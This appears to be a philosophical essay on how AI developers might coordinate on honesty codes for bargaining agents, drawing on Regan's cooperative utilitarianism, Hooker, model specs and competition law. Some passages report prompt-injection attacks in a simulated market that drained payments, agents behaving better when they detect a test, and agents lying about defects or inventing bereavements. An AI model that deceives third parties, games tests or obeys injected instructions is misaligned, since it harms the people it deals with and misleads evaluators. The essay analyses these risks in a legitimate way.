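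Without a cue, developers can do worse by aiming for the best pattern than by settling for a slightly inferior one. If A and B each tossed a coin between the guarded and moderate codes, the expected total would be 9.5, because both might choose the moderate code and produce only 6. They could guarantee 10 by both choosing the guarded code. Regan recommends this sort of compromise when it is the best pattern that everyone can find. He also considers randomising with better odds. If each developer chose the moderate code with a probability of one in six, the expected total would rise to about 10.17, although a company might not think a gain of 0.17 worth the embarrassment of choosing its code at random.

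### Rivals that respond

So far the non-cooperators have kept the same code whatever their rivals did. But D might change its code when its rivals change theirs, even if it cares only about profit, and Regan requires cooperators to allow for such reactions.

In the earlier case, A, B and C are cooperators choosing between the moderate and partisan codes. If all three install the moderate code, D might install it too, perhaps because its customers would otherwise leave. Or D might train its own agents to find and exploit honest agents, which would reduce the total from 14 to 7. In both versions, D stays partisan and behaves as before if fewer than three of the others are moderate.

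| Moderate codes among A, B and C | Total if D stays partisan | Total if D would join three moderate developers | Total if D would exploit three moderate developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If D would join them, the cooperators should all install the moderate code, for a total of 20. D still isn't a cooperator, because it isn't trying to produce the best total. If D would exploit them, they should all install the partisan code, for a total of 8. An unconditional rule to be moderate would produce only 7. Act consequentialism would permit the outcome with a total of 7 as well as the one with 8, since any developer that abandoned the moderate code alone would lower the total from 7 to 6.

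D's present code may look the same in all three cases, so A, B and C cannot choose well just by watching how D's agents behave today. Knowing that D wants profit isn't enough either. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd study a related problem, in which owners who want to maximise profits set their managers' incentives before the companies compete, then leave business decisions to the managers. In equilibrium, the owners pay a manager more than the marginal profit from his decision if companies compete by setting quantities, and less if they compete by setting prices.

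Fershtman and Judd ask what serves each owner, so their result doesn't show what would be best for everybody. It does suggest that a profit-seeking company's choice of incentives can depend on the kind of competition it faces. D's response to a moderate code could also depend on the kind of competition, so the cooperators would have to study the market as well as D's intentions.

A non-cooperator can also make the cooperators' decision easier. Suppose D's managers care only about profit but will install the moderate code whatever the others do, because they fear lawsuits. With D's code fixed, each further moderate code raises the total, from 4 to 6, then to 14 and then to 20. The moderate code is therefore the best choice for each of A, B and C, whatever the other two do. All three theories now recommend it, and nobody needs to work out who is cooperating.

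### Choosing a code and following it

The developers follow cooperative utilitarianism when they choose a code, but their agents don't have to follow it when they bargain. If A has installed the moderate code and a buyer asks about the bicycle's latch, A's agent answers truthfully without first checking who built the buyer's agent, whether that company is a cooperator, or whether a lie would raise the total.

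Regan discusses a similar division of labour, in which people use his theory to choose a method for making later decisions. He points out that this choice can itself be a coordination problem, since it might be worth Whiff's while to apply cooperative utilitarianism to the buttons only if Poof does so too. The theory remains adaptable when people use it at this higher level. A's available acts are then the codes it could install, and the consequences of each code include everything A's agents would do under it. Unlike Whiff, who chooses a method for himself, a developer chooses one for a program that will act on behalf of other people.

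If developers put Regan's procedure into the agents themselves, a thorough inquiry into the other side's motives could easily cost more than the deal was worth. The median price in Anthropic's employee market, for example, was $12. An agent allowed to lie to non-cooperators would also do serious harm whenever it mistook an honest agent for a dishonest one.

A fixed code may also be useful as a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. It suggests that delegation stops people from changing course during the game and so limits emotional reactions to what the other players do. The participants set up agents for themselves, so the results don't show how a company would choose a code for its customers. But they give some reason to think that people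 can decide differently, and more fairly, before bargaining starts than in the middle of it.

A fixed code can be nuanced. It could tell an agent to be honest with everybody and to ask for proof when a claim matters and the agent cannot check it. It could even tell the agent to be more cautious with some developers' agents than with others. Each of these is another option on the developer's list, and the developer should compare them by their results, including the effects of mistakes agents would make in applying them.

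The comparison must also allow for failures in training. Suppose that when A, B and C try to install the moderate code, each has the same independent chance of producing partisan agents instead. If D is partisan and each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, the expected total when all three try is about 11.8, well above the 8 they would get if they all installed the partisan code. If each attempt succeeds only two times in three, the expected total is exactly 8. Below that rate, trying to install the moderate code gives a lower expected total than installing the partisan code, even though A, B and C are all sincere.

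### Whether a company can be a cooperator

Regan's cooperators have aims and beliefs, and it is not obvious that a company has either. A's engineers may care about third parties, its owners about profit, and its customers about a bargain, but the running example treats A as having a single set of aims and beliefs.

Some philosophers think that an organised group can be an agent with intentions distinct from those of its members. On that view, A could be a cooperator if its procedures led it to choose a code for the sake of the best joint total and then to carry out the choice. Disagreement among the staff wouldn't disqualify it, any more than a passing temptation would disqualify Whiff. But having owners who would reverse the decision as soon as profits fell would disqualify it, because Regan requires cooperators to be able as well as willing to do their part, and by this he partly means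 that they won't backslide at the last minute.

Customers usually have no say in the code, so A can be a cooperator even if they want the best deal for themselves. But if they would leave a moderate A for a partisan D, A has to take this into account, just as it does D's own responses.

Businesses that build products on A's model have more influence over its agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a platform that offers a shopping agent. The platform's system prompt makes the agent prefer certain sellers and limits the options it offers, even when a lower price is available. The user still gets a suitable item and may not notice anything wrong, but the agent is working partly for the platform. A might sincerely choose a moderate code and find that its business customers had changed many of its agents so that they no longer followed it. To do its part in the best joint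 pattern, A would have to restrict what a system prompt can change, or predict what those businesses will do and choose its code accordingly.

One can also apply the theory only to people, on the ground that only individuals make decisions. A cooperating manager at A would then have to find out which people at both A and B were cooperators. A's owners might not be, and their behaviour might limit what she could achieve. Suppose C and D are partisan and A's owners veto the guarded code because it loses sales. The pattern worth 11 is then unavailable. The best remaining pattern, worth 9, is for A to be moderate and B guarded, so the veto also changes what the people at B should do.

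Cooperative utilitarianism can also account for changes in a company's ownership. Regan addresses the theory to people at particular times, so Jones on Tuesday and Jones on Wednesday count as two agents who must coordinate, much as Jones and Smith must. A company before and after a takeover can count as two agents in the same way. If A will have new owners next year who would switch its agents to the partisan code, B has a cooperator to work with now but must prepare for A to become a non-cooperator, however sincere A's present managers are.

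## Whether cooperating developers can recognise one another

Suppose D will install the partisan code, while A and B are cooperators and know this about each other. C has announced that it will install the moderate code. If C keeps its word, A and B should install the moderate code too, for a total of 14. If C breaks its word, installing the moderate code gives a total of only 6, whereas staying partisan would have given 8. Regan's theory requires A and B to be right about C, but it includes no method for finding out what C will do.

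A and B might want to know whether C is trying to bring about the best total or only looking after its profits, which code C actually installs, and whether C's agents follow that code when they deal with customers. Evidence about one can be poor evidence about the others, since a company can publish an excellent code for selfish reasons, or sincerely install a code that its agents often break.

### When a profit motive matters

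Regan writes that it would "do no harm" if cooperators counted an outsider as one of them and the outsider ended up acting as the best pattern of behaviour for the enlarged group required.

Suppose C cares only about profit and installs the moderate code because customers like it. If A and B mistake C for a cooperator, they work out the best pattern for three developers, install the moderate code and produce 14. If they recognise C's motive but correctly predict its code, they work out the best pattern for two developers. They still install the moderate code and produce 14, so buyers deal with the same honest agents.

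A and B don't need to know C's motive if they already know what C will do. Usually they don't, so knowing the motive helps them predict it. A profit-seeking C will probably abandon the moderate code if the partisan one becomes more profitable, leaving A and B with a total of 6. A cooperating C might also change its code, but only if that would raise the total, and A and B could predict the change from the figures they use themselves.

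The motive matters especially when everyone is partisan to begin with, because C's agents then behave the same way whether or not C is willing to change. A and B need to know what C would do if it expected them to be moderate.

Companies' statements about their motives do little to show which developers would cooperate, because commercial and public aims overlap. Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success, and calls that success central to its mission of making the transition to powerful AI safe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents wide access to AI as a core reason for publishing the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A company could write either statement whether it would keep an honest code at a loss or drop it after a bad quarter. Better evidence would be a developer keeping a code that had cost it a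 lot of money.

### What developers publish

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be courteous to an AI agent it negotiates with, which may be a copy of Claude, if that agent is courteous too. Claude doesn't have to follow the other agent's instructions, and may treat it with suspicion if it is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. In general, Claude should apply the same values and judgement to other AI systems as to humans in the same roles. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest with a human on the other side of a negotiation, so Claude should presumably be honest with that human's AI agent too. Claude can respond to another agent's conduct without knowing which company built the agent.

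OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects.

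One of OpenAI's examples comes close to illustrating the difference between a moderate and a partisan code. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who asks ChatGPT to use any means it can to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline's customer service replies that it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, as a partisan agent would, and has to admit that it has failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

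Both companies also want their models to be wary of outsiders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of a third party hiding malicious instructions in a website, which could lead a model to pursue the wrong objective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version makes manipulation by third parties a separate category of risk. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in an email or a search result as information rather than as orders it must follow. An agent that followed either company's document would therefore share some of the guarded code's caution as well as the moderate code's honesty.

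A rival reading these documents would still not know exactly how a particular agent will behave. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. It also expects to revise the document. OpenAI distinguishes root-level rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Mowshowitz points out that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. He adds that, according to Anthropic's model Opus, users could already do this before the change.

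The documents also differ in how easily an outsider could detect a violation. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, but it acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Relying on judgement is therefore a disadvantage for a developer that wants its competitors to trust it, because a competitor would find it harder to prove that an agent had been inconsiderate than to catch it inventing a bereavement.

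Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app mainly list kinds of output the app should avoid. xAI began publishing the system prompts of its Grok models in 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them. A system prompt shows some of an agent's instructions, but not the dispositions the model acquired in training. Meta has released the weights, or internal parameters, of many of its models. Outsiders can examine these models closely but can also retrain them to be more partisan, so a competitor would have to know who had modified an agent's model, and how.

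### Whether models follow their published codes

A developer may publish a code before its models comply with it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version of the Model Spec. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise its principles.

OpenAI had measured compliance with an earlier version in March. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the document. In one test, a developer told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user then asked for three. The model complied only if it wrote one. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a median of 6 or 7 as compliant.

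The oldest model, GPT-4o, complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent, and the two newest, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, in 84 and 87 per cent. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the document since it trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and the highest scorer, which might suggest bias, but the researchers checked the scoring guides against human verdicts on sample responses and reviewed disagreements by hand.

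Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often similar situations arise. The prompts were also simple, everyday text requests that did not cover agents at work or people trying to trick a model. A seller's agent facing a persistent buyer involves both, so a high score is weak evidence about how an agent will treat third parties in a market.

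A score of 87 per cent also does not mean that a developer has an 87 per cent chance of having installed the moderate code. The running example treats each developer's agents as either moderate or partisan, but a real model might be honest in most deals and lie in a few. The harm depends on which deals it lies in and on whether buyers stop trusting all agents after discovering a few lies.

Harder tests show where a code's wording contributes to the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios in which a model could not fully honour two legitimate values at once, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They found more than 70,000 scenarios in which responses diverged significantly. It was 5 to 13 times as common for all of the OpenAI models tested to violate OpenAI's specification when disagreement was high.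 They traced many of these problems to principles that contradicted one another or were open to several readings. Loyalty to a principal and fairness to a third party can easily conflict in this way, so two developers could sincerely adopt the same text and end up with agents that behave differently.

Trading experiments raise a further problem because one side's agents can change how the other side's agents behave. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made speed 10 to 30 times as advantageous as quality. In some trials, the researchers had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, including by hiding instructions in messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, but some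 other models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But if a moderate developer's agents resembled GPT-4o, its partners would overestimate what they could achieve together. The agents would be honest, but the developer's customers would lose so much to D's agents that the total might fall well below 14. A and B therefore need to know how capable C's agents are, as well as whether C has told them to be honest.

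A and B can check some of this by sending test buyers to ask C's agents questions whose answers the buyers already know. If partisan agents lied about a defect in three out of ten enquiries, independently each time, ten test enquiries would miss the lying only about 3 per cent of the time. The method is less reliable if agents can recognise a test and behave better during it. It also measures only C's present conduct, so it would not show that C planned to change its code next month.

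### Pledges that depend on other pledges

There is recent evidence of AI companies making commitments in response to one another, though these concern the pace of development and outside evaluation, not loyalty codes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would match this commitment.

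If Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised only to match the other, both could have kept their promises by doing nothing, just as Whiff and Poof can copy each other without pushing. But Anthropic committed first and unconditionally, so if it admits evaluators, OpenAI must do so too to keep its pledge. The exchange shows that a company can commit first and draw a response from a competitor. It doesn't show that either company is a cooperator in Regan's sense, since a wish for public approval or a fear of regulation could have motivated both commitments.

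Being the first to adopt a loyalty code can be more dangerous than being the first to admit evaluators. In the running example, a lone moderate developer makes everyone worse off. A company that admits evaluators when no others do may put itself at some disadvantage, but there is no obvious reason why it would make everyone worse off.

A, B and C could avoid this risk with a different pledge, in which each promises to install the moderate code if all three sign. If only A and B sign, neither has to do anything and the total stays at 8. If C signs as well, all three must install the moderate code to keep their word, and they produce 14. Whether everyone has signed is settled before anyone chooses a code, so the three can't all keep the promise by remaining partisan. But the pledge is useful only if the signatories are reliable. A dishonest C could sign it, stay partisan, and leave A and B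 with 6.

Evaluators inside the companies might make such a pledge easier to trust. They could compare the code a developer publishes with the one it uses in training, and test the finished agents without the agents' principals knowing. But Amodei proposed them for a different purpose, and an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities might not check whether a shopping agent lies to strangers.

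### Acting on a probability

A and B may investigate C and still have only an estimate of how likely C is to cooperate. Suppose they think C is a cooperator with probability *q*. If it is, it will install whichever code the plan calls for, and if not, it will install the partisan code. If the plan is for cooperators to install the moderate code, the total is 14 with probability *q* and 6 otherwise, so the expected total is 6 + 8*q*. If the plan is for them to install the partisan code, the total is 8. The moderate code is therefore better when *q* exceeds 0.25.

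The moderate code can be worth trying even if C is unlikely to cooperate, because A and B would gain 6 if they are right about C and lose only 2 if they are wrong. The required probability is even lower if a cooperating C will install the moderate code whatever A and B do. If A and B then chose partisan codes, a cooperating C would be the only moderate developer and the total would be 4, so the expected total from choosing partisan codes would be 8 − 4*q*. The moderate code would be better whenever *q* exceeded one in six.

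Unreliable training has the opposite effect. If each developer that tries to install the moderate code has an independent one-in-ten chance of producing partisan agents, *q* has to exceed about 0.38 rather than 0.25.

A and B also need to agree about *q*. Suppose A puts it at 0.4 and B at 0.1. Each acts on its own estimate and assumes the other will make the same choice, so A installs the moderate code and B the partisan one. The total is 6 if C is moderate and 4 if it isn't, and in both cases they would have done better if both had stayed partisan. Where competition law allows it, they would do well to compare evidence before choosing.

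Evidence about C is most valuable when *q* is near 0.25. If A and B could find out for certain whether C was a cooperator, they would produce 14 if it was and 8 if it wasn't, for an expected total of 8 + 6*q*. When *q* is 0.25, this total is 9.5, which is 1.5 more than the best they can expect without knowing. When *q* is 0.9, the improvement is only 0.2.

A and B can use the same reasoning to decide how much weight to give a published code. Suppose they start by giving C a one-in-five chance of being a cooperator, so they intend to be partisan. C then publishes a moderate code, as every cooperator would. If every non-cooperator would publish one too, A and B learn nothing. If three-quarters of non-cooperators would, the chance that C is a cooperator rises to one in four, and A and B have no reason to prefer either code. If only half would, the chance rises to one in three, and the expected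 total from the moderate code rises to about 8.7. A published code is therefore better evidence of cooperation if it is expensive for an insincere company to publish, for example because customers could sue over broken promises.

These calculations replace Regan's objective requirement with a subjective one, so A and B can gamble sensibly on C and still fail to satisfy cooperative utilitarianism.

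### Bacharach's unreliable teams

In *Interactive Team Reasoning* (1999), the economist Michael Bacharach studied a more general problem, which he called an unreliable team interaction. Each member of a group has only some probability of acting as part of the team. The team's best plan is the one with the highest expected value given that some members may not take part, and those who do take part each follow their share of it.

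In the original case of Whiff and Poof, suppose each is independently a cooperator with probability *w*, and non-cooperators never push. If the cooperators' plan is to push, the total is 10 when both agents are cooperators, which has probability *w*², and 6 when neither is, which has probability (1 − *w*)². Otherwise only one agent pushes, and the total is 0. The plan's expected value is therefore 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)².

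If cooperators instead do not push, the result is always 6. The first plan is better when 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)² exceeds 6. This simplifies to 16*w*² > 12*w*, so *w* must exceed 0.75.

Whiff gets a different answer if he already knows he is a cooperator. He then thinks the plan to push will produce 10 if Poof is also a cooperator and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 10*w*, which is greater than 6 whenever *w* exceeds 0.6.

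The table shows why the answers differ, using 100 pairs of agents and a value of 0.7 for *w*.

| Cooperators in the pair | Number of pairs | Total for each pair if cooperators push | Total for each pair if cooperators don't push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiff and Poof | 49 | 10 | 6 |
| Whiff alone | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Poof alone | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Across all 100 pairs, the average total is 5.44 if cooperators push and 6 if they don't. But a Whiff who knows he is a cooperator can ignore the last two rows. In the remaining 70 pairs, pushing produces 10 in 49 and 0 in 21, for an average of 7. A cooperating Poof reasons the same way about the 49 pairs in which both cooperate and the 21 in which only he does. Each counts all 49 successes but only half of the 42 failures, because he leaves out the 21 pairs in which only the other cooperates.

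Whiff is right that, given that he is a cooperator, the plan to push has an expected value of 7. But if every cooperator between 0.6 and 0.75 reasoned as he does, the average result over all pairs would be worse than if none of them pushed. Someone choosing a plan for the whole group before knowing who will cooperate should use 0.75.

Bacharach's approach can be extended to the developers. Suppose D is partisan and A, B and C each have an independent probability *w* of being a cooperator. If cooperators install the moderate code and the others install the partisan one, the expected total is 8 − 12*w* + 18*w*², which exceeds 8 when *w* is more than two-thirds. If A takes its own cooperation for granted, it calculates an expected total of 4 + 4*w* + 6*w*², which exceeds 8 when *w* is more than about 0.55.

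A should use the lower figure only if its managers are sure that it will do its part. Knowing its current intentions may not be enough, because they may be planning a code that A will install next year, after a change of owners or a training run that could go wrong. If they aren't sure, they should include in the calculation the chance that A itself will fail, as B and C have to.

Both of Bacharach's thresholds depend on the agents failing independently. Suppose instead that A, B and C face the same commercial pressure, and that either all three keep the moderate code or all three abandon it. The total is then either 14 or 8. The worst totals in the example, 4 and 6, occur when only one or two developers keep the code, so planning to be moderate can no longer do harm, however small the chance of success.

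## Whether the standard must be one public and stable code

A developer that acts on estimates like these may change its code from one year to the next because its opinion of its rivals has changed. A rule consequentialist can object that nobody outside the company would then know what to expect from its agents. This objection rests on people's need for a moral standard that tells them what to expect, and it doesn't depend on a fixed code always producing the highest total.

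### What a public code makes possible

Suppose A publishes a moderate code and keeps to it. A buyer who asks about the bicycle's latch can rely on the answer. If the agent lies, she can quote the clause it broke, and a manager who wants to drop that clause has to do so in public. If A instead publishes Regan's principle, the buyer learns only that A's agents will be honest when honesty is part of the best joint pattern for the willing developers. To predict what the agent will do, she would have to know what A believes about B, C and D, and to criticise it she would have to show that those beliefs were false.

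Hooker borrows John Rawls's test for whether rules are fit to be public, which is that "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects". He also holds that only wrong acts are blameworthy, and that a wrong act is blameworthy unless the person has an excuse. Act consequentialists usually hold that one should blame people if and only if blaming them does the most good. They may therefore have to blame someone who followed the recommended way of deciding and also did the act with the best results, which Hooker finds extremely counterintuitive.

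Regan's theory avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't separate the standard for right action from the procedure for meeting it. For Regan, the right act is the one a person reaches by following the theory successfully. But nobody can carry out the full procedure, and the simplified version he recommends in practice is again separate from the standard. A could use that version conscientiously, misjudge C, and so act wrongly while following Regan's advice.

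Some philosophers think morality is public by nature. According to Hooker, Susan Wolf describes morality as a practice, a loose institution whose rules assign roles, penalties and defences, and David Copp thinks its purpose is to help people live together with little conflict. Hooker accepts this picture but says it needs its own argument. A consequentialist who thinks of morality as a project for doing good has no reason to start from that picture.

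### Morality as a joint undertaking

Regan also regards morality as something people do together, but he means the people actually taking part. He thinks firm rules can get in the way of their cooperation. A person who relies on rules may slip into what he calls "Pontius Pilatism", keeping his own hands clean and leaving the overall consequences to take care of themselves. Regan sees no place in a consequentialist theory for rules about how far someone has a right to pursue his own interests without considering other people's. The moderate code resembles such a rule, since it lets an agent press its principal's case as long as it doesn't deceive.

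Regan can still accept published codes. In a note, he allows that a utilitarian might support laws or public rules of organisations that seem to work in just this way. He also says that cooperators need no promises or agreements in theory but will find them useful in practice, for exchanging information and coordinating. Publication can be part of the best joint pattern. The total of 20 for four moderate codes assumes that buyers have stopped asking for inspections and deposits, and they won't stop until they know the agents are honest, so four secret moderate codes would be worth less.

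Regan can thus give the buyer almost everything she wants, but he can't assure her that A won't abandon the code when a better tool comes along. He notices a similar difficulty for act utilitarians. They can coordinate with each other fairly easily because they share a goal, but they have a harder time convincing distrustful people with ordinary moral views that they will keep their word. Regan argues that they could do so, and that having their views known is no special handicap, but he does not claim that they always would. A's customers, like those distrustful people, have less reason to rely on A if they know it would change its code to raise the total, since what they want is a good deal on a bicycle.

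### When changing a code is expensive

Developers install codes in their models in advance. Changing a code means retraining the model, testing it again and informing customers, so a requirement that depends on participation may not change often.

Suppose each change loses 1.5 units. D is partisan throughout, and C is partisan this year but will join A and B next year if they are moderate by then. The table leaves out C's own losses.

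| Plan for A and B | Total this year | Total next year | Cost of changes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate in both years | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| Partisan, then moderate | 8 | 14 | 3 | 19 |
| Partisan in both years | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

If A and B considered only this year, they would install the partisan code. Over the two years, they do best by installing the moderate code from the start, although they could do better by waiting if the loss from each change were less than 1.

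The loss involved in changing codes can also be a reason to keep a moderate code after a partner leaves. If A, B and C are all moderate and C's new owners then turn partisan, A and B could raise the yearly total from 6 to 8 by switching, but the two changes would cause a one-time loss of 3. Switching is worthwhile only if they expect C to stay partisan for at least two years. Cooperative utilitarianism therefore recommends a stable code in many cases, but only while keeping it does more good than changing it. Hooker's theory would keep the code even if changing it involved no loss.

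Since Regan addresses his theory to agents at a particular time, A's present managers must also treat the company's future managers as people who may or may not cooperate. Starting with the moderate code is worthwhile only if next year's managers keep it; otherwise A and B will have given up 2 units this year for nothing. But managers have more influence over their successors than over rival companies. They can sign contracts that require honest agents, or publish a promise that would be embarrassing to withdraw, so publication is useful even to a developer that accepts Regan's theory and rejects Hooker's.

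### Several equally good patterns

Cooperators who know and trust one another may still choose different patterns if several are equally good. In an example from Regan, Charlotte and Emily can each cross a plot of grass worth 10 units. One crossing does 3 units of damage and two destroy the grass, while each crossing is worth 4 to the person who makes it. The total is 10 if neither crosses, 11 if exactly one does and 8 if both do. It is equally good for either woman to cross alone, so Charlotte can't work out from these values whether she or Emily should cross.

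If both stay off, they are sure of a total of 10. If each tosses a coin, the expected total is also 10. If each crosses with a probability of one in four, the expected total rises to 10.25. These are the two methods Regan recommends when people have no cue to guide them.

Real cases usually offer cues about who should act. In the example of a public lawn where 100 of 1,000 possible crossings would be best, Regan points out that barefoot children do less damage than people in cleated shoes, and that some walkers save more time than others. Each walker could estimate how many others have a better reason to cross, and cross only if that number is below 100. The total would probably not be exactly 100, but the result would probably be better than if everyone stayed off.

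Regan also suggests a method that requires no comparison. If 100 people each have ten of the 1,000 opportunities and each person crosses once, there are exactly 100 crossings. Each walker has to coordinate only with himself at other times. The method suits developers less well, because two companies that took turns with the demanding role would have to change their codes every time.

A published code can settle which developer adopts which code without an agreement. In the version of the earlier example where C and D are partisan, the total is 11 if either A or B is guarded (honest, but unwilling to make deals it cannot verify) and the other is moderate. If A publishes a guarded code first and B believes it, B's only best choice is the moderate code, which gives a total of 11, compared with 10 for another guarded code and 7 for a partisan one.

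The difficulty returns if both companies publish on the same day. Two guarded codes are worth 10 and two moderate ones only 6, so a developer that can't tell whether its rival is about to publish does better to announce the guarded code. After a clash, both might change at once and clash again. They could avoid this with a convention that whoever published later changes its code. Hooker breaks ties by choosing the code closest to conventional morality. This helps when one pattern is more familiar than another, but it doesn't settle which of two similar companies should be guarded.

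### What rivals may agree

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so it matters whether developers can coordinate without one. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements. A company that decides alone to publish an honest code, and keeps to it, ordinarily makes no agreement, even if its rivals read the code and respond. If it circulated drafts to its rivals and waited for their signals before committing, a court might find an understanding between them.

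The content of a shared code matters too. Developers who promise that their agents will not lie about defects can still compete on price and quality, but a promise that buyers' agents will not open with very low offers directly limits bargaining over price. The moderate code forbids exploitation as well as deception, and two rivals would take a serious legal risk if they defined "exploitation" in a way that limited hard bargaining. They would also take a serious legal risk if they divided customers between them so that one could be guarded and the other moderate.

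A good purpose does not always excuse an agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. European law can exempt a restrictive agreement that brings benefits, but only if consumers receive a fair share of them and the restriction is indispensable. A rise in total value would not be enough by itself to justify an agreement in either system.

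When C and D refuse and only the moderate and partisan codes are available, A and B do best if both adopt the partisan code, so Regan's theory can require them to do so. The law would treat such an agreement especially harshly, because competitors would be agreeing to deceive their customers' trading partners. A and B would therefore have to arrive at this pattern without discussing it.

### Pessimism as an excuse

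When the number of developers willing to cooperate falls from three to two, the required code changes from moderate to partisan. A developer that wants the profits from a partisan code therefore has a motive to believe its rivals are unwilling to cooperate.

Under cooperative utilitarianism, a false belief about the other developers is no excuse. If A, B and C are all willing to cooperate but each believes the others are not, all three install the partisan code and produce 8. According to act consequentialism, none of them has done wrong, but according to cooperative utilitarianism, all three have failed to identify the cooperators. Outsiders will find it hard to prove this failure, though, and the developers may sincerely believe their own excuses. Hooker observes that bias towards ourselves leads us to underestimate the size and probability of the harm we might do to others. The same bias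 could just as easily lead a company to underestimate the chance that its competitors will behave well.

To see how much bias would make a fixed code safer, suppose D is partisan and C is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to cooperate. A and B judge C jointly, and a willing C installs the same code as they do. If A and B always judge correctly, the total is 14 when C is willing and 8 when it is unwilling, for an average of 11. That is 1 unit more than the average of 10 they get by installing the moderate code whatever they think of C. They lose this advantage if they wrongly dismiss a willing C one time in three. If they also trusted an unwilling C as often as they dismissed a willing one, an error rate of one in four would eliminate it.

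Dismissing a willing C loses 6, while trusting an unwilling one loses only 2. Hooker makes a more general point about such differences by comparing two ways of deciding, each of which leads to 1,000 acts. Under the first, 990 acts do the most good possible and 10 are disasters. Under the second, all 1,000 fall slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good overall, although it never selects the best act.

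A fixed code is not safer in every market. If C were willing only one time in ten, A and B would average 6.8 by always being moderate. They would average 8.4 by using their judgement, even if they dismissed a willing C one time in three.

Regan can accept these calculations, because he recommends rules of thumb that people set aside when they have better information. A sensible rule here would be to assume that a rival is willing to cooperate until there is strong evidence that it isn't. But the developer who applies this rule also judges the strength of the evidence, and may profit from the answer. An outside body that counted the willing developers would reduce the temptation to judge rivals unwilling, provided the companies could not choose a body that shared their pessimism.

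### The buyer's complaint

Even if A judges C correctly, someone can still have a complaint against A. Suppose C and D do refuse, A installs the partisan code for the sake of the total, and A's agent tells a buyer that a dangerous latch is sound. The buyer can object that she did not cause C's refusal, and that A owed honesty to her, not to C.

In its non-consequentialist form, this complaint rests on a claim that belongs to the buyer. She could give it up, but C's bad behavior does not forfeit it, and benefits to strangers do not cancel it. Immanuel Kant's well-known argument for this view is that someone taken in by a false promise could not agree to what the deceiver is doing, so the deceiver uses that person merely as a means.

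A rule consequentialist can make a similar complaint. Hooker and Fletcher distinguish rules that intuitively bind people whatever others do, such as the rule against killing innocent people, from rules that may not bind when other people's moral views are bad. The rule against walking on a lawn is plausibly of the second kind when others have already ruined the lawn. The rule against lying to a stranger about her safety seems closer to the first kind, because the lie harms her whether or not other sellers are lying too.

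On the other side, Hooker describes an objection from David Lyons, who thought it unfair to make people bear the burden of following a rule that others ignore when their compliance achieves nothing. Douglas Portmore adds that they would have no sufficient reason to comply. In the developers' case, much of that burden falls on A's own customers, whose honest agents lose to dishonest ones. A could answer them by publishing its code, since customers who chose an honest agent would then have accepted the risk, unlike the deceived buyer.

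The consequentialist replies to the buyer that if A had spared her, other innocent people would have a complaint. The total drops from 8 to 6 when A and B are moderate rather than partisan, and the people who lose those 2 units did not cause C's refusal either. If A refused to deceive her, it would keep its hands clean but leave those people worse off, as in Regan's remark about Pontius Pilate.

A non-consequentialist will reply that C and D inflict most of those losses, whereas A would be the one lying to the buyer. The disagreement is then about whether it matters to A who does the deceiving. Hooker, unusually, would forbid the lie without holding that one bad act of your own is worse than two equally bad acts by other people. He therefore has to base the ban on the value of a shared code rather than on any special badness in A's own lies.

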